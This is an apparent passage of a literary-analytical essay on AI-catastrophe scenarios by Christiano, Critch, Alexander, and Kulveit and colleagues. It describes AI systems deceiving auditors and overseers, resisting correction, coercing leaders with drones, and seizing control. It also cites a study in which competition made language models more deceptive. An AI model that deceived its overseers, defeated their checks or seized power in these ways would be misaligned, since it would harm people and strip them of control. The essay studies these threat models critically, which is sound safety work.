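In 2021, Christiano and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discussed how the two parts relate in the comments on Ngo's post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. Ngo had assumed that Part I was about limited systems that optimise a measure. He thought that systems that deliberately planned to suppress reform would look more like misaligned agents. Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to draw that distinction. He was agnostic about whether AI systems would pursue the measured goals or unrelated values they had picked up in training, and he didn't think it mattered much. In a later clarification, he treated the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of power-seeking by misaligned AI, and called power-seeking the main way the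 problem becomes permanent. The opponents of Part II were thus already in Part I, among the "millions of optimizers" that resist repair, though few readers would have recognised them.

### How much a reader can picture

Ngo had returned to the post earlier to quote the examples of influence-seeking agents he remembered in it. When he reread it, he found that "it's all very vague", and he lowered his confidence in the scenario. He singled out the description of the cascade, which didn't explain what the automated systems were doing or separate recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. He also asked whether AI would have to control the military or only basic infrastructure, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time.

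A vague claim leaves more ways to be right, but Ngo's objection was that, without details, he couldn't tell whether any plausible series of events led from a local shock to a permanent loss. He also seems to have remembered a more concrete text than the one Christiano wrote, perhaps because readers fill in the gaps in an outline like the ignored order, though this is only one reader's experience.

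Shah had also found the post light on detail, but he thought Part II in particular was still a good abstract description of what he himself was trying to prevent. A researcher who wants to stop influence-seeking from arising in training can use such a description without knowing the exact sequence of events, but a reader trying to picture the catastrophe needs answers to Ngo's questions. Christiano filled in more of the events when he retold the story in 2021.

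Zack Davis didn't understand Part II when he first read it, but later decided that it was the classic "treacherous turn", happening "piecemeal across Society in different systems" instead of in one superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term for the moment when an AI that has cooperated while weak becomes strong enough to act against people. Davis valued the post for showing how this could happen in a world that AI had already changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had made a similar comparison in 2019. He matched Bostrom's sequence of covert preparation, treacherous turn and takeover to Christiano's, treating the ignored order as the takeover.

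The comparison explains why Part II feels familiar even though it has no mastermind. It also shows a difficulty that Bostrom's version lacks, because a single AI can choose when to act, but in Part II many systems have to turn against people at about the same time. Ngo pointed out that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He wrote that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely.

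Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on the forum, replied that a catastrophe might be a faster or safer way for the systems to gain influence, especially if they expected people to take their influence back. He also doubted that they would need much coordination, citing China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords, each for his own advantage. Ngo thought the need for coordination would matter more or less depending on how powerful each system was. Coordinating a catastrophe against the opposition of other systems seemed difficult to him if each had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had the power of a country.

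The reviewer niplav, who called Part II a "collective treacherous turn", also saw a problem with the timing, because each system would gain by moving before the others but an early move would warn people. Christiano's crisis partly solves this, since every system can observe a war or a large cyberattack and use it as a signal without consulting the rest. Each would still have to judge whether enough others would turn too, and Christiano never shows a system making that judgment.

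## The Production Web: the same story told with the roles exchanged

In Part II of *What failure looks like*, many AI systems have to turn against people at about the same time. In Critch's Production Web stories, nobody has to choose when to act. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* traces the outcome to a process that would continue no matter who took part. Critch introduces the idea with the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant.

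If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which is why Critch calls the process robust. It is agent-agnostic because the people choosing the route at the front can swap places with those following at the back, and the group still arrives. He adds that the easiest way to keep one person away from the restaurant is sometimes to talk the whole group out of going. He suspects that some routes to catastrophe are similar, in that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough to stop them, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society.

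The walkers in the example want to eat, but nobody in the Production Web wants to end up where the story ends. In Critch's stories, competition keeps everyone moving in place of a shared wish. He describes it as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does with temperature. A company that slows down to consult its staff loses business to one that doesn't, and the economy as a whole keeps getting faster.

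### From management software to the last of the water

In version 1a, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and rival technology companies turn it into "management assistant" software. The software analyzes a company's cash flow, work and messages, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct staff without them and even settle disputes. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

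The most automated companies can negotiate faster and more inventively than the rest, and they build a small economy by trading with one another. Some of them can make almost anything with robots, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers. Together they form the production web, which can run without input from outside companies. One member then develops an assistant for engineers, which can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies.

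The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail that would make an audit useful. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies and can't stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen then run out.

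Critch keeps the tone benign for most of the story. The workers leave with "very generous retirement packages", and everyone can buy a wealth of goods at very low prices. Critch mentions that antitrust policy relies on the consumer welfare standard, which judges a company's conduct by whether it harms consumers, for instance by raising prices. A lawyer suing the production web would therefore have to show harm to people who have more than ever before. Christiano used prosperity to mislead the people in Part I of his story, and Critch goes further by making it a legal defence.

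The companies' aims sound almost as harmless. They could "loosely be described" as maximising production, although their true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that their developers tuned in the early days of the software boom. But the word "appeasing" suggests that the companies' interests already differ from humanity's, because people usually appease someone whose resistance they fear. Critch later describes the companies' facilities as "well-defended" without mentioning who built the defences or against whom.

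The board members, "concerned and overwhelmed", are the only people in version 1a whose feelings Critch describes. Later, "we humans" eventually realise the truth "with collective certainty", and Critch explains in the same sentence that it is too late. In reality, people discover this kind of thing at different times. An auditor suspects something and her minister dismisses it, until a newspaper gets hold of the file. In Critch's story everyone learns everything at once, so there is no period when some people know and others don't, which is when most of the drama would happen.

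In the last sentence, vital resources "gradually become depleted or destroyed, until humans can no longer survive". "Depleted" and "destroyed" imply that someone did these things, but "become" presents them as changes that simply happen. "Can no longer survive" likewise describes people's deaths as the loss of an ability, without anyone killing them. Critch explains that machines don't need these resources, which gives the companies a reason to neglect them but doesn't explain how the companies use them up. A reader who tries to name the actors has to imagine a particular company ruining the last farmland, and every other company declining to sell food to people who would pay anything for it.

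### What the edits change

Critch tells the story again as version 1b, in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and as version 1c, in which banks and governments adapt.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jobs to go | Managers | Engineers | Managers |
| Software that comes later | An assistant for engineers | An assistant for managers | As in 1a |
| Banks | Too slow, so companies switch to digital currencies | As in 1a | Some automate and keep the companies' business |
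| Governments | Can't learn much from audits | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract companies |
| Appeals for a shutdown | None mentioned | None mentioned | Fail, because a shutdown would mean civil war |
| Last paragraph | Resources run out | The same | The same |

He prints the later versions as corrected copies of the first, with his additions in bold and a line through what he has removed. In 1b, he crosses out "managers" and writes "engineers", and he replaces "CEOs" with "CTOs" (chief technology officers). The sentences still work, although readers of fiction normally expect it to matter who does what. Seeing this may teach readers what "agent-agnostic" means faster than the definition does.

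The edits also lead readers to skim the ending, in which humans go extinct. Anyone comparing the versions soon learns to look for the bold type and skim the rest. In 1b, Critch even replaces several paragraphs with a note in brackets that the details are the same. He reprints the last paragraph unaltered, so it has no bold type to draw readers' attention.

Genette used the term "repeating narrative" for telling several times what happened once, as when several witnesses in a novel describe the same event. Critch's versions are alternatives, so at most one of them could come true. Repeating the story mainly makes the ending seem inevitable, rather than adding another point of view.

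Version 1c produces that effect most convincingly because it includes people who resist. Regulators ask the companies and their banks to explain how their spending will benefit society. But the countries that ask for less attract more companies and grow richer, and the stricter countries relax their rules or "fall behind in significance". Some people appeal to their governments to shut the production web down. The governments don't try, because they would have to fight both the companies and the people who depend on them for survival. A reader who thought after 1a that the regulators hadn't been paying attention now has to explain what they should have done instead.

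Critch uses the same method in a much shorter story about two countries that deter each other with the threat of annihilation. The story has two versions, and everyone dies in both. In one, an automatic system retaliates after a false alarm, and in the other, human officers receive the same false alarm and retaliate as instructed.

The unchanged paragraph is weak evidence, though, because the ending stays the same only by Critch's choice. He varies which jobs are automated first and how the banks respond, but he always keeps the competitive pressure and the companies' opaque objectives, the parts a sceptic would want to see changed. Christiano made a similar complaint in the comments under Critch's post. He thought competition would most obviously do harm through war or insecure property rights, and that the differences between the versions had little effect on how likely those were.

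Critch explains the outcome in two ways, both beginning with the words "humanity was destroyed". The first continues with "by" and refers to many agents together, while the second continues with "because" and describes competition without mentioning any agents. The remedy suggested by the first is to give every agent a strong preference against pushing humans aside. The second suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and creating more cooperative ways for companies and countries to deal with each other. Critch considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. Both explanations are hard to tell as a story, because the first has too many characters and the second has none, and this is the difficulty behind his remark about the default cast of our narratives.

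### Moloch and the battery company

Some of Critch's colleagues told him that the Production Web reminded them of Moloch. Scott Alexander used the name in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* for the process that keeps a system going even when everyone in it hates it. He took it from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which describes a Moloch whose mind is "pure machinery" and whose fingers are "ten armies". In the Bible, Moloch is a god whose worshippers were said to sacrifice children (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, 2025).

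In one of Alexander's examples, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. When the island fills up, the rats that abandon art and search for food survive a little more often. After some generations the art is gone, although no rat set out to end it. Alexander thought that imagining a demon as the cause, without believing in one, makes it easier to notice how far such a system is from being an agent.

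Unlike the Production Web, Moloch gives readers someone to hate. The myth also suits the argument because the worshippers make the sacrifice themselves, hoping to get something in return. But a monster encourages readers to look for a hero who can kill it, when the remedy would be an agreement among competitors. Critch decided not to treat his processes as agents because he thought doing so would confuse more than it helped. He evidently found such language hard to avoid, though. When he compares his versions, he writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" which jobs disappear first, using quotation marks to show that he doesn't mean the verb literally.

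Alexander found a more effective way to show the loss in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars and gives everyone involved their own reason for taking part. The inventor believes in progress, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the supply chain, a suburban mother needs a car to take her child to soccer practice. Alexander then replaces these people one at a time. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots make them, another algorithm runs the company, and an automated fund owns it. Finally he replaces the mother too, and the batteries power trucks that carry raw materials to other companies.

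Each replacement makes commercial sense and removes one human purpose from the company. Critch describes nearly the same process, but he introduces his managers and engineers only when software takes over their work, so they have no purposes to lose. Alexander's readers can feel the loss of the soccer practice because he describes it before it disappears.

Alexander also imagined how such an economy might sustain itself. One company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and they trade with each other until they have covered the universe with both. He then objected to his own story, because the first companies had to sell to people, and later ones had to sell to people or to companies that did. He also thought, though he wasn't certain, that humans should always be "the stockholders of last resort", since ownership leads back to people however many funds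 lie in between. He could see people dropping out of the economy only by accident. If a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from any human customer, and each layer wanted something slightly different from the one before, the mine might end up serving nobody.

### Whether competition excludes people

Critch's process depends on companies nearly always taking the efficient option. One reviewer, who ranked his post among the most important on the subject, found this assumption unconvincing. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to what a company does. Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* makes a related criticism, that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish. It suggests that making them only 95 per cent selfish would go a long way towards letting niceness win.

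These objections might only slow the process down. Christiano's went further, because he was willing to assume perfectly efficient companies. If the software running a company is aligned with its shareholders, the company can still automate every job, trade at full speed and produce as much as its rivals. He asked three questions that no scene in the Production Web answers. He asked when such a company would use its resources against its owners, why an aligned chief executive wouldn't tell the board what was going wrong, and how machines that could keep factories supplied with electricity would fail to keep people supplied with food and air.

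Critch replied with something close to one. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to proceed without them. The software may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. The board tells it to proceed anyway, because "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to negotiate a halt.

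This exchange is easier to picture than anything in the three versions because it has two parties, a warning, and a decision that a reader can imagine going the other way. It also sets the loss of control in an ordinary meeting, where the directors know roughly what they are giving up.

Christiano thought the Production Web described a different problem. He saw an AI that keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board really wants as a standard example of misalignment, and as the kind of system people would get if they made no progress on alignment. On his reading, the companies' software is defective, and competition mainly explains why people give it so much freedom.

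Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 looks like 1 but comes to almost nothing, about 10^-43, when multiplied by itself a million times. Alexander's hundred layers rely on the same kind of arithmetic. That arithmetic would describe a real economy only if the small errors accumulated and nobody corrected them. Christiano and Critch disagreed about whether anyone would correct them.

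Shulman, who had wanted Christiano to mention robot armies, argued that governments could intervene. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing their own extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that everyone, including them, was going to die. A few governments could then force a slowdown, and they were rich enough to accept the cost and still stay ahead. He conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice. But he thought it would be very hard for competition among company boards to end in extinction unless the AI systems had failed their own users badly.

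Critch was less confident in governments. He put the chance that two or more cultures would lose control of AI by competing with each other, and go extinct as a result, at 10 per cent or more this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent at most. To explain how competition could have this result while governments were watching, he described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that puts efficient business first grows up inside one of them. It changes things too gradually to alarm the leaders on either side, and it makes its own culture more productive than the rival. By the time that culture's leaders want to restrain it, they can't, and the rival lets a similar subculture grow to keep up.

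Christiano asked why people who want only power would outcompete people who care about human welfare but also invest for the future. Critch answered that the second group would often find it easiest to gain influence by copying the first or investing in it. He added that the power-seeking parts of each culture would cooperate well because they wanted the same thing. Christiano tested this idea on two widget industries, one American and one Chinese. An American company that gave its methods to Chinese companies would lose money, and competition would tend to eliminate it. He couldn't see why the two industries would cooperate better than the two countries. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but aligned companies could make the same bargain.

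Later evidence supports part of Critch's case. In an October 2025 paper whose abstract Language Log reprints, Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales test, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing. On simulated social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The models misled people even when the researchers had told them to stay truthful. Competition can therefore make an AI system less honest in a simulation. But this deception helped the models sell, so it doesn't answer Christiano's question about when a company would turn against its own shareholders.

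### The owner who saves too little

Christiano also tried to estimate how quickly competition would reduce people's share of the economy. That share should shrink because people consume part of their wealth, while a company with no purpose except growth can reinvest nearly everything. He imagined an owner who saves 95 per cent when the average is 99 per cent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, the owner's share has fallen by about half.

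The exact figure depends on how wealth grows. If everyone's wealth doubles each round and people then consume part of it, the economy grows by a factor of 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 per round and the owner's wealth by 2 × 0.95 = 1.90. The owner therefore keeps 0.95/0.99, or about 96 per cent, of the previous share each round. The economy takes about 13.5 rounds to grow 10,000-fold, and by then the owner's share has shrunk to about 57 per cent of its original size, a fall of about 43 per cent.

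If the growth rate is instead proportional to the saving rate, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and the share falls by about 31 per cent. Christiano's "half" was a little high on either assumption, which slightly strengthens his point.

In the first calculation, the owner is also about 5,700 times richer than at the start. Growth can't create more farmland, and land might become more expensive as everyone else gets richer. But if its price rose in proportion to total wealth, the owner could still afford 57 per cent as much land as before. For the owner's share to fall to 1 per cent, the economy would have to grow by a factor of about 10^33.

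Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but disagreed about the early years, when companies are racing and a small advantage might decide which survive. Christiano's example doesn't settle that disagreement, because its owner keeps control of the property throughout. The example also applies only to people who have property, though the workers in the Production Web do have some, because Critch's story gives them generous retirement packages.

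By Christiano's figures, competition alone leaves people owning a smaller share of an immensely larger economy. They might lose much of their say in how it develops, but they could still buy food. For Critch's last paragraph to follow, somebody would have to take the farmland from its owners or refuse to sell them what grows on it. That could be a company that stops obeying its shareholders or an army that seizes land in a war, but all three versions avoid actors and events of this kind.

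Oxygen is a better example for Critch because nobody owns the atmosphere. Thousands of companies could each damage it a little without stealing from anyone or disobeying a shareholder. The air would become unbreathable only if governments kept failing to limit the damage while their own advisers told them what was happening.

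## What happens when the same authors add dates, numbers and events

Critch's first three versions include no one who takes land or power by force, but the fourth does. This is Version 1d, also in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells the story by day and month and reaches its crisis at the start of the second year. Christiano also retold his story in 2021, at greater length than in Part I and with examples from finance, manufacturing and war. Each author kept his thesis and added detail, so the retellings are a rough test of whether an agentless story can stay agentless once readers learn what happens in it.

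### From day 1 to year two

Critch thinks fast stories suit computer scientists, because machines make most of the decisions and a writer can specify what happens more fully. Version 1d begins when a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency called GasCoin. To get people to use it, CoinMart gives away software for building decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. In the story, these are programs that search the web for profitable deals, arrange them by email and keep a share of the proceeds.

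| Time | What the DAOs do | How people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–60 | Grow to several dozen and trade for computing power | Companies do business with them |
| Days 90–180 | Run anonymous news sites and make deals with almost every major company | Customers enjoy free goods, and few people notice who is behind them |
| Months 6–12 | Build free houses and farms | Nearly everyone is pleased, and some religious leaders call it a miracle |
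| Start of year two | Arrange nuclear disarmament and start covering the Earth with factories | The public celebrates |
| The following months | Divide the planet among three DAOs and fortify it | People understand too late and die |

For the first three months, the DAOs mostly do what an ambitious trading firm would do. The news sites are the first sign of a strategy. The DAOs hide who runs the sites, and the reports are true but chosen to make companies more willing to deal.

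The free houses lower the price of other people's homes, so many homeowners receive cars, yachts and sometimes new houses "to deter them from regulatory opposition". The workers in version 1a also received generous retirement packages, but Critch gave no reason for them. Here he gives one, which implies that somebody made the gifts for that purpose.

At the start of year two, a news site announces that a DAO has persuaded every nuclear-armed state to give up its weapons. Critch adds that some leaders "are visited by lethal autonomous drones to encourage their compliance", and in the same sentence the public celebrates. "Visited" and "encourage" are mild words for an armed threat. Critch gives the threat half a sentence and doesn't treat it as a turning point, although afterwards no government has nuclear weapons to use against the DAOs.

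Three DAOs then start building factories that build more factories. When one pulls ahead, they avoid a conflict by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three cones, and each fortifies its own share against the other two. Version 1d thus specifies who defends the companies' facilities and against whom, which Version 1a left unclear.

The last sentence is word for word the one from the slow versions. In this version, three organisations have been covering the farmland with factories, so the ending has a cause and culprits, but the sentence still includes neither.

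A reader who reviewed the post found a "treacherous turn" in Critch's fast stories but mentioned none in the slow ones, which instead require people to keep failing to coordinate even though they have reasons and opportunities to shut the systems down. But the turn is hard to locate in version 1d. The drones are the best candidate, though the DAOs have been manipulating people since about day 90 and nothing suggests that their aims have changed. Critch's other fast story, about two countries that deter each other, has a false alarm rather than a betrayal.

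### What the housing figures prove

Critch is most exact about the free houses. A team of ten carpenters, helped by robots, builds a house in six hours, and about 100,000 carpenters finish 10,000 houses a day. That total is right if each of the 10,000 teams builds one house a day. Teams working in shifts around the clock would finish 40,000.

By the end of month 12, more robots have raised the rate to 100,000 houses a day, which Critch calls fast enough to house about a billion people during their children's lifetimes. At four people to a house, that would take about seven years, so he could have claimed far more. Other figures are shakier. He writes that six hours nearly matches the human record of 3.5 hours, though it is about 70% longer. He also says 100,000 carpenters are almost a tenth of the world's total, which would mean only one carpenter for every 7,000 or 8,000 people.

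Critch could correct all of this without changing his account of the loss of control. The figures make the gifts believable, which helps explain why hardly anyone objects. But they measure construction, and he gives no comparable figure for control, such as how many governments could still shut down a DAO on day 150. A reader who has just checked the number of carpenters may assume that he worked out the rest of the story as carefully.

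Each factory in Critch's scenario takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If every factory covered one square kilometre and none ran out of resources, their number would multiply by six each day, and the descendants of a single factory would cover all the land on Earth in less than 11 days. Critch has these events take months. Shortages could explain the difference, but he gives no figure for them.

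### Safeguards that work

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* appeared in April 2021. Christiano had written it a few months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it. He described it as a story in which alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. "Outer" refers to the assumption that the systems pursue the goal people trained them to pursue, which is to make the world look good to whoever is judging it.

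The story starts with a boom in which AI runs factories and warehouses, picks investments and helps design military drones. Investors can't tell whether it's a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up and want a share. Soon nobody can judge a factory design by looking at it, so people judge by results. Shareholders get paid, customers like the products, and American cities survive in simulated wars.

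Then small things go wrong. The narrator's AI financial adviser buys into a Ponzi scheme, and the narrator's factory reports an excellent quarter without any revenue to match. People successfully fix these problems by penalising results that later turn out to be fraudulent, auditing the auditors and installing more cameras.

This scenario fills in a part that Christiano left almost blank in 2019. One repair after another succeeds, and each removes a kind of failure that might have alarmed people. Nobody deploys the crude systems that cheat immediately. The remaining systems are very good at preventing reports of trouble, and other systems of the same kind check their work.

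The military, which Shulman had found missing from the earlier post, is present from the first paragraph. At one point, untraceable drones descend on cities "to steal and kidnap and extort", until new regulations make it possible to hold someone responsible. Christiano calls this terrifying, then adds in brackets that it never gets that bad, because people would fix the problem first. He needs the threat to justify the extra surveillance, but he also needs a society competent enough to respond in time.

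For a while, people can still shut everything down. Their own forecasts show what would happen to a country that stopped while China went on, and they are getting beautiful new homes. AI watchdogs warn them about real dangers, and at first they act on the warnings. Later, the watchdogs can always produce a frightening story, and people can no longer tell which of these stories are true. One auditor finds no problem, while another, trained to be more sceptical, always finds one but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Investigators take a factory apart and follow a piece of machinery along the supply chain, and still can't tell what it's for.

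Unlike anyone in Part I, these investigators try to regain some control and fail. The passage also avoids the problem with Hobson's crime report form, which was easy to notice because it was easy to picture. Christiano lets readers picture the investigation but leaves the abuse, if there is any, as obscure to them as to the investigators.

One reader compared the style to club music in which the pitch keeps rising and the bass always seems about to drop, and felt that most paragraphs were the first half of something whose second half never came. The repairs help to produce this effect because each one ends a particular worry but leaves the world harder to understand, so readers don't get the relief that a solved problem usually brings. Readers can also see the repairs change from one round to the next, from early penalties that make sense to everybody to later regulations that work for reasons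 no human can follow. Iterative telling tends to hide this kind of change.

The scenario ends in a takeover. The systems deceive their overseers and use force against anyone who tries to intervene, and people end up dead or powerless. Christiano writes much of this in the passive. Data centres "are seized" and people "are stopped or killed", much as an order "is ignored" in the 2019 post. He then briefly gives the missing actors a point of view, describing the result "from the perspective of the machines", for whom everything is now perfect.

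The systems still have their original goal, a world without bad news, and force has become the surest way to achieve it. Christiano noted that the failure would usually come earlier if the systems had some other goal and behaved well only to gain power. The long peaceful period therefore depends on systems whose goals are nearly right, and on a society that he suspected was more competent and unified than the real one. He could also imagine stories in which AI commits fraud everywhere, people yell at each other, and civilisation collapses much sooner.

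He gave no dates, but he had roughly three years in mind and thought the process might take from three to thirty. He wrote that a much slower version would be significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

### A workforce that nobody can dismiss

In an AXRP podcast interview that December, Filan (2021) asked Christiano how misaligned AI could be much worse than a really bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was fairly good, but he imagined ten bad employees for every human being, or 100 billion in a world of 10 billion people, doing virtually all the important thinking. An employer can dismiss one person who embezzles a little money, but these employees might have taken the machinery that people would need to hire anyone else.

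The ratio of ten to one bears directly on control, unlike the number of carpenters. The image is also easy to grasp because most people have had a job or depended on someone else's work. But employees have wishes of their own, so the comparison adds agents to a process that was described without any. Some of these employees would also be armed, since Christiano expected AI to run most of the militaries that mattered unless people were very careful. He conceded that "employee" might be a weird or politically loaded metaphor.

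He also used it to explain the repairs. An employee who cares only about performance reviews can still do plenty of good work. If the employee fools his manager for a week, she can start judging each week's work a month later, and eventually three years later. Each change stops the misconduct she has seen so far, so what remains is always of a kind she has never seen. The worst kind would leave her unable to review anyone.

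Christiano's default picture was quieter. In it, a very rich person gives instructions to subordinates, "and then somehow nothing really ends up ever happening". This person can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible. The military leaders in Part II, by contrast, discover that someone or something has ignored their order. Christiano expected the world to "gradually drift off the rails" because he didn't expect people to push back very hard. He thought that if they did, the result would look more like an outbreak of violent conflict.

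In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he describes much the same world and openly calls the outcome a takeover. He compares the AI systems to people deciding whether to join a revolt or a coup, where joining makes sense only if enough others do. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) used "takeover" broadly enough to include Part I as well, because they required only that AI systems with undesirable goals end up making the most important decisions.

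### Where the force comes in

Both retellings introduce force at the point where people might still interfere. Critch's drones visit leaders who have nuclear weapons, and Christiano's machines stop or kill people who would intervene. Detail about houses, cameras or audits doesn't bring in force, and most of Christiano's story has plenty of such detail without a seizure of power.

Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and these two aren't independent. Christiano called Critch's post similar to his own in many ways, and said a wider community's attempts to refine such stories had shaped his. Both authors also changed more than the amount of detail. Critch shortened the timeline from years to months, so the DAOs can't wait for people to stop paying attention. Christiano chose an outcome worse than he expected and continued the story past the point where Part I stops. He had already told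 Shulman that a robot takeover would follow Part I after perhaps a year, so the later stopping point alone might explain the ending.

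## "Gradual Disempowerment": an argument in place of a story

When Critch and Christiano retold their stories with more events, each added the use of force. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, avoids this difficulty by not telling a story. It has no dates or characters and reaches its conclusion, human extinction, by argument alone. The Production Web had already described an economy that stops needing people, and *Gradual Disempowerment* extends the idea to culture and the state.

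Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems aligned partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
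4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

### What institutions get from people

Kulveit and colleagues use "implicit alignment" to mean the protection people get because institutions need them. A government that taxes wages has a reason to build schools and roads even if no minister cares about children, because it wants skilled workers who can get to their jobs. In the comments under Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, one reader contrasted such a country with one whose rulers can do without schools because it has rich gold deposits near its ports.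 The same reader mentioned Belarus, where people protested after Lukashenko's disputed election but seemed to have no bargaining power.

People are aware of voting, but parents rarely think about what the government gains from their child's education. Governments funded mainly by gold or oil give some idea of what happens when a state needs its citizens less, though even they need soldiers and clerks.

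Another reader asked why modern economies support so many people who don't work, if institutions look after people because they need them. The reply was that people with jobs care about their relatives. If so, pensioners and small children are safe partly because other people are useful, and that protection could weaken if nobody were useful.

Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 because they measure the same output twice, once as income and once as spending. Firms pay their workers, who then decide which firms get the money back by choosing what to buy. If AI did all the work, wages would disappear, along with much of what people now spend.

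But much of the other 40 per cent also goes to people, as owners of shares, buildings and land. The figures show how much people depend on jobs, but not that owners would lose anything, and this became one of the main objections to the paper.

### One sequence, three times

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes the same five stages for the economy, culture and the state. The last two are relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs.

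| | Economy | Culture | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works now | People earn wages and spend them | People create ideas, choose among them and pass them on | Citizens pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies |
| Why it has served people | Firms need workers and customers | Ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out with them | Governments need citizens' work and cooperation |
| How AI replaces people | It does the work and makes more of the decisions | It produces art and news and provides company | It supplies revenue, administration and security |
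| Relative disempowerment | People are rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy | Human traditions survive within a culture that machines largely produce | Citizens live well under governments they can't influence |
| Absolute disempowerment | People can't afford what they need to live | Ideas that harm people spread unchecked | Governments no longer protect people's basic needs |

Critch also told one story three times, but his versions were alternatives to one another. In "Gradual Disempowerment", all three columns describe the same years, and readers have to combine them. But a paper has to discuss one system before another, and readers tend to mistake the order of discussion for the order of events.

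At least one careful reader found a story in the paper, although it tries not to tell one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025) is a set of rough notes by a reviewer who spent a couple of days on the paper. In the discussion below the notes, he explained that he had inferred a sequence from the order of the paper's sections, in which people lose their economic power first and only then their influence over culture and the state. He therefore argued that people would keep their money and, with it, their influence. One of the paper's authors objected that this ignored a main part of the argument, which is that the losses reinforce one another.

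### Mostly "could", sometimes "will"

Most of the paper's verbs are conditional. In the abstract, AI "can weaken" human control, distortions "may be mutually reinforcing", and the result "could lead to" an irreversible loss. Such verbs suit an argument about many possible futures, but they keep readers at a distance because it is hard to worry about a danger that isn't tied to a particular day.

The executive summary is bolder. Kulveit and colleagues use "will" eight times in it, mostly for the social process. Decision-makers "will soon face pressures", and those who resist "will eventually be displaced". They give no date more specific than "soon". They return to the conditional for the ending, which "could plausibly lead to human extinction". They are thus more confident about familiar things, such as companies lobbying governments, than about the catastrophe that makes those things important.

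"Gradual Disempowerment" attributes much of the action to pressures and incentives. Incentives push companies to influence states, and the summary says that pressures on one system "bleed into the others". The closest thing to a character is an imagined sceptic, who takes no part in events but asks whether technology hasn't usually made people better off and whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and stop it. The paper answers these objections.

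### Coffee, conquest and cattle

The paper's most memorable images come from outside the future it describes. One is a consumer buying coffee, an everyday act that shows how ordinary people influence the economy. Her money rewards the café, the café's orders reward coffee growers, and millions of such purchases help decide what farmers plant. But the image also suggests that she will go on having money and a choice of cafés, which the paper's argument gives reason to doubt. "Gradual Disempowerment" does not include a later scene in which she finds that her order no longer matters.

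"Gradual Disempowerment" also mentions Indigenous cultures that flourish while remaining marginal in a larger society. This example explains relative disempowerment better than the definition does, because it shows that people can live well without control over the future. They can keep a language alive, make art and raise happy children while others decide what happens to the surrounding land. The example also brings settlers, soldiers and officials to mind, because Indigenous peoples didn't become marginal through a general loss of competitiveness. As with Clarke's example of New Zealand, a reader who knows the history will look for their counterparts in the AI story.

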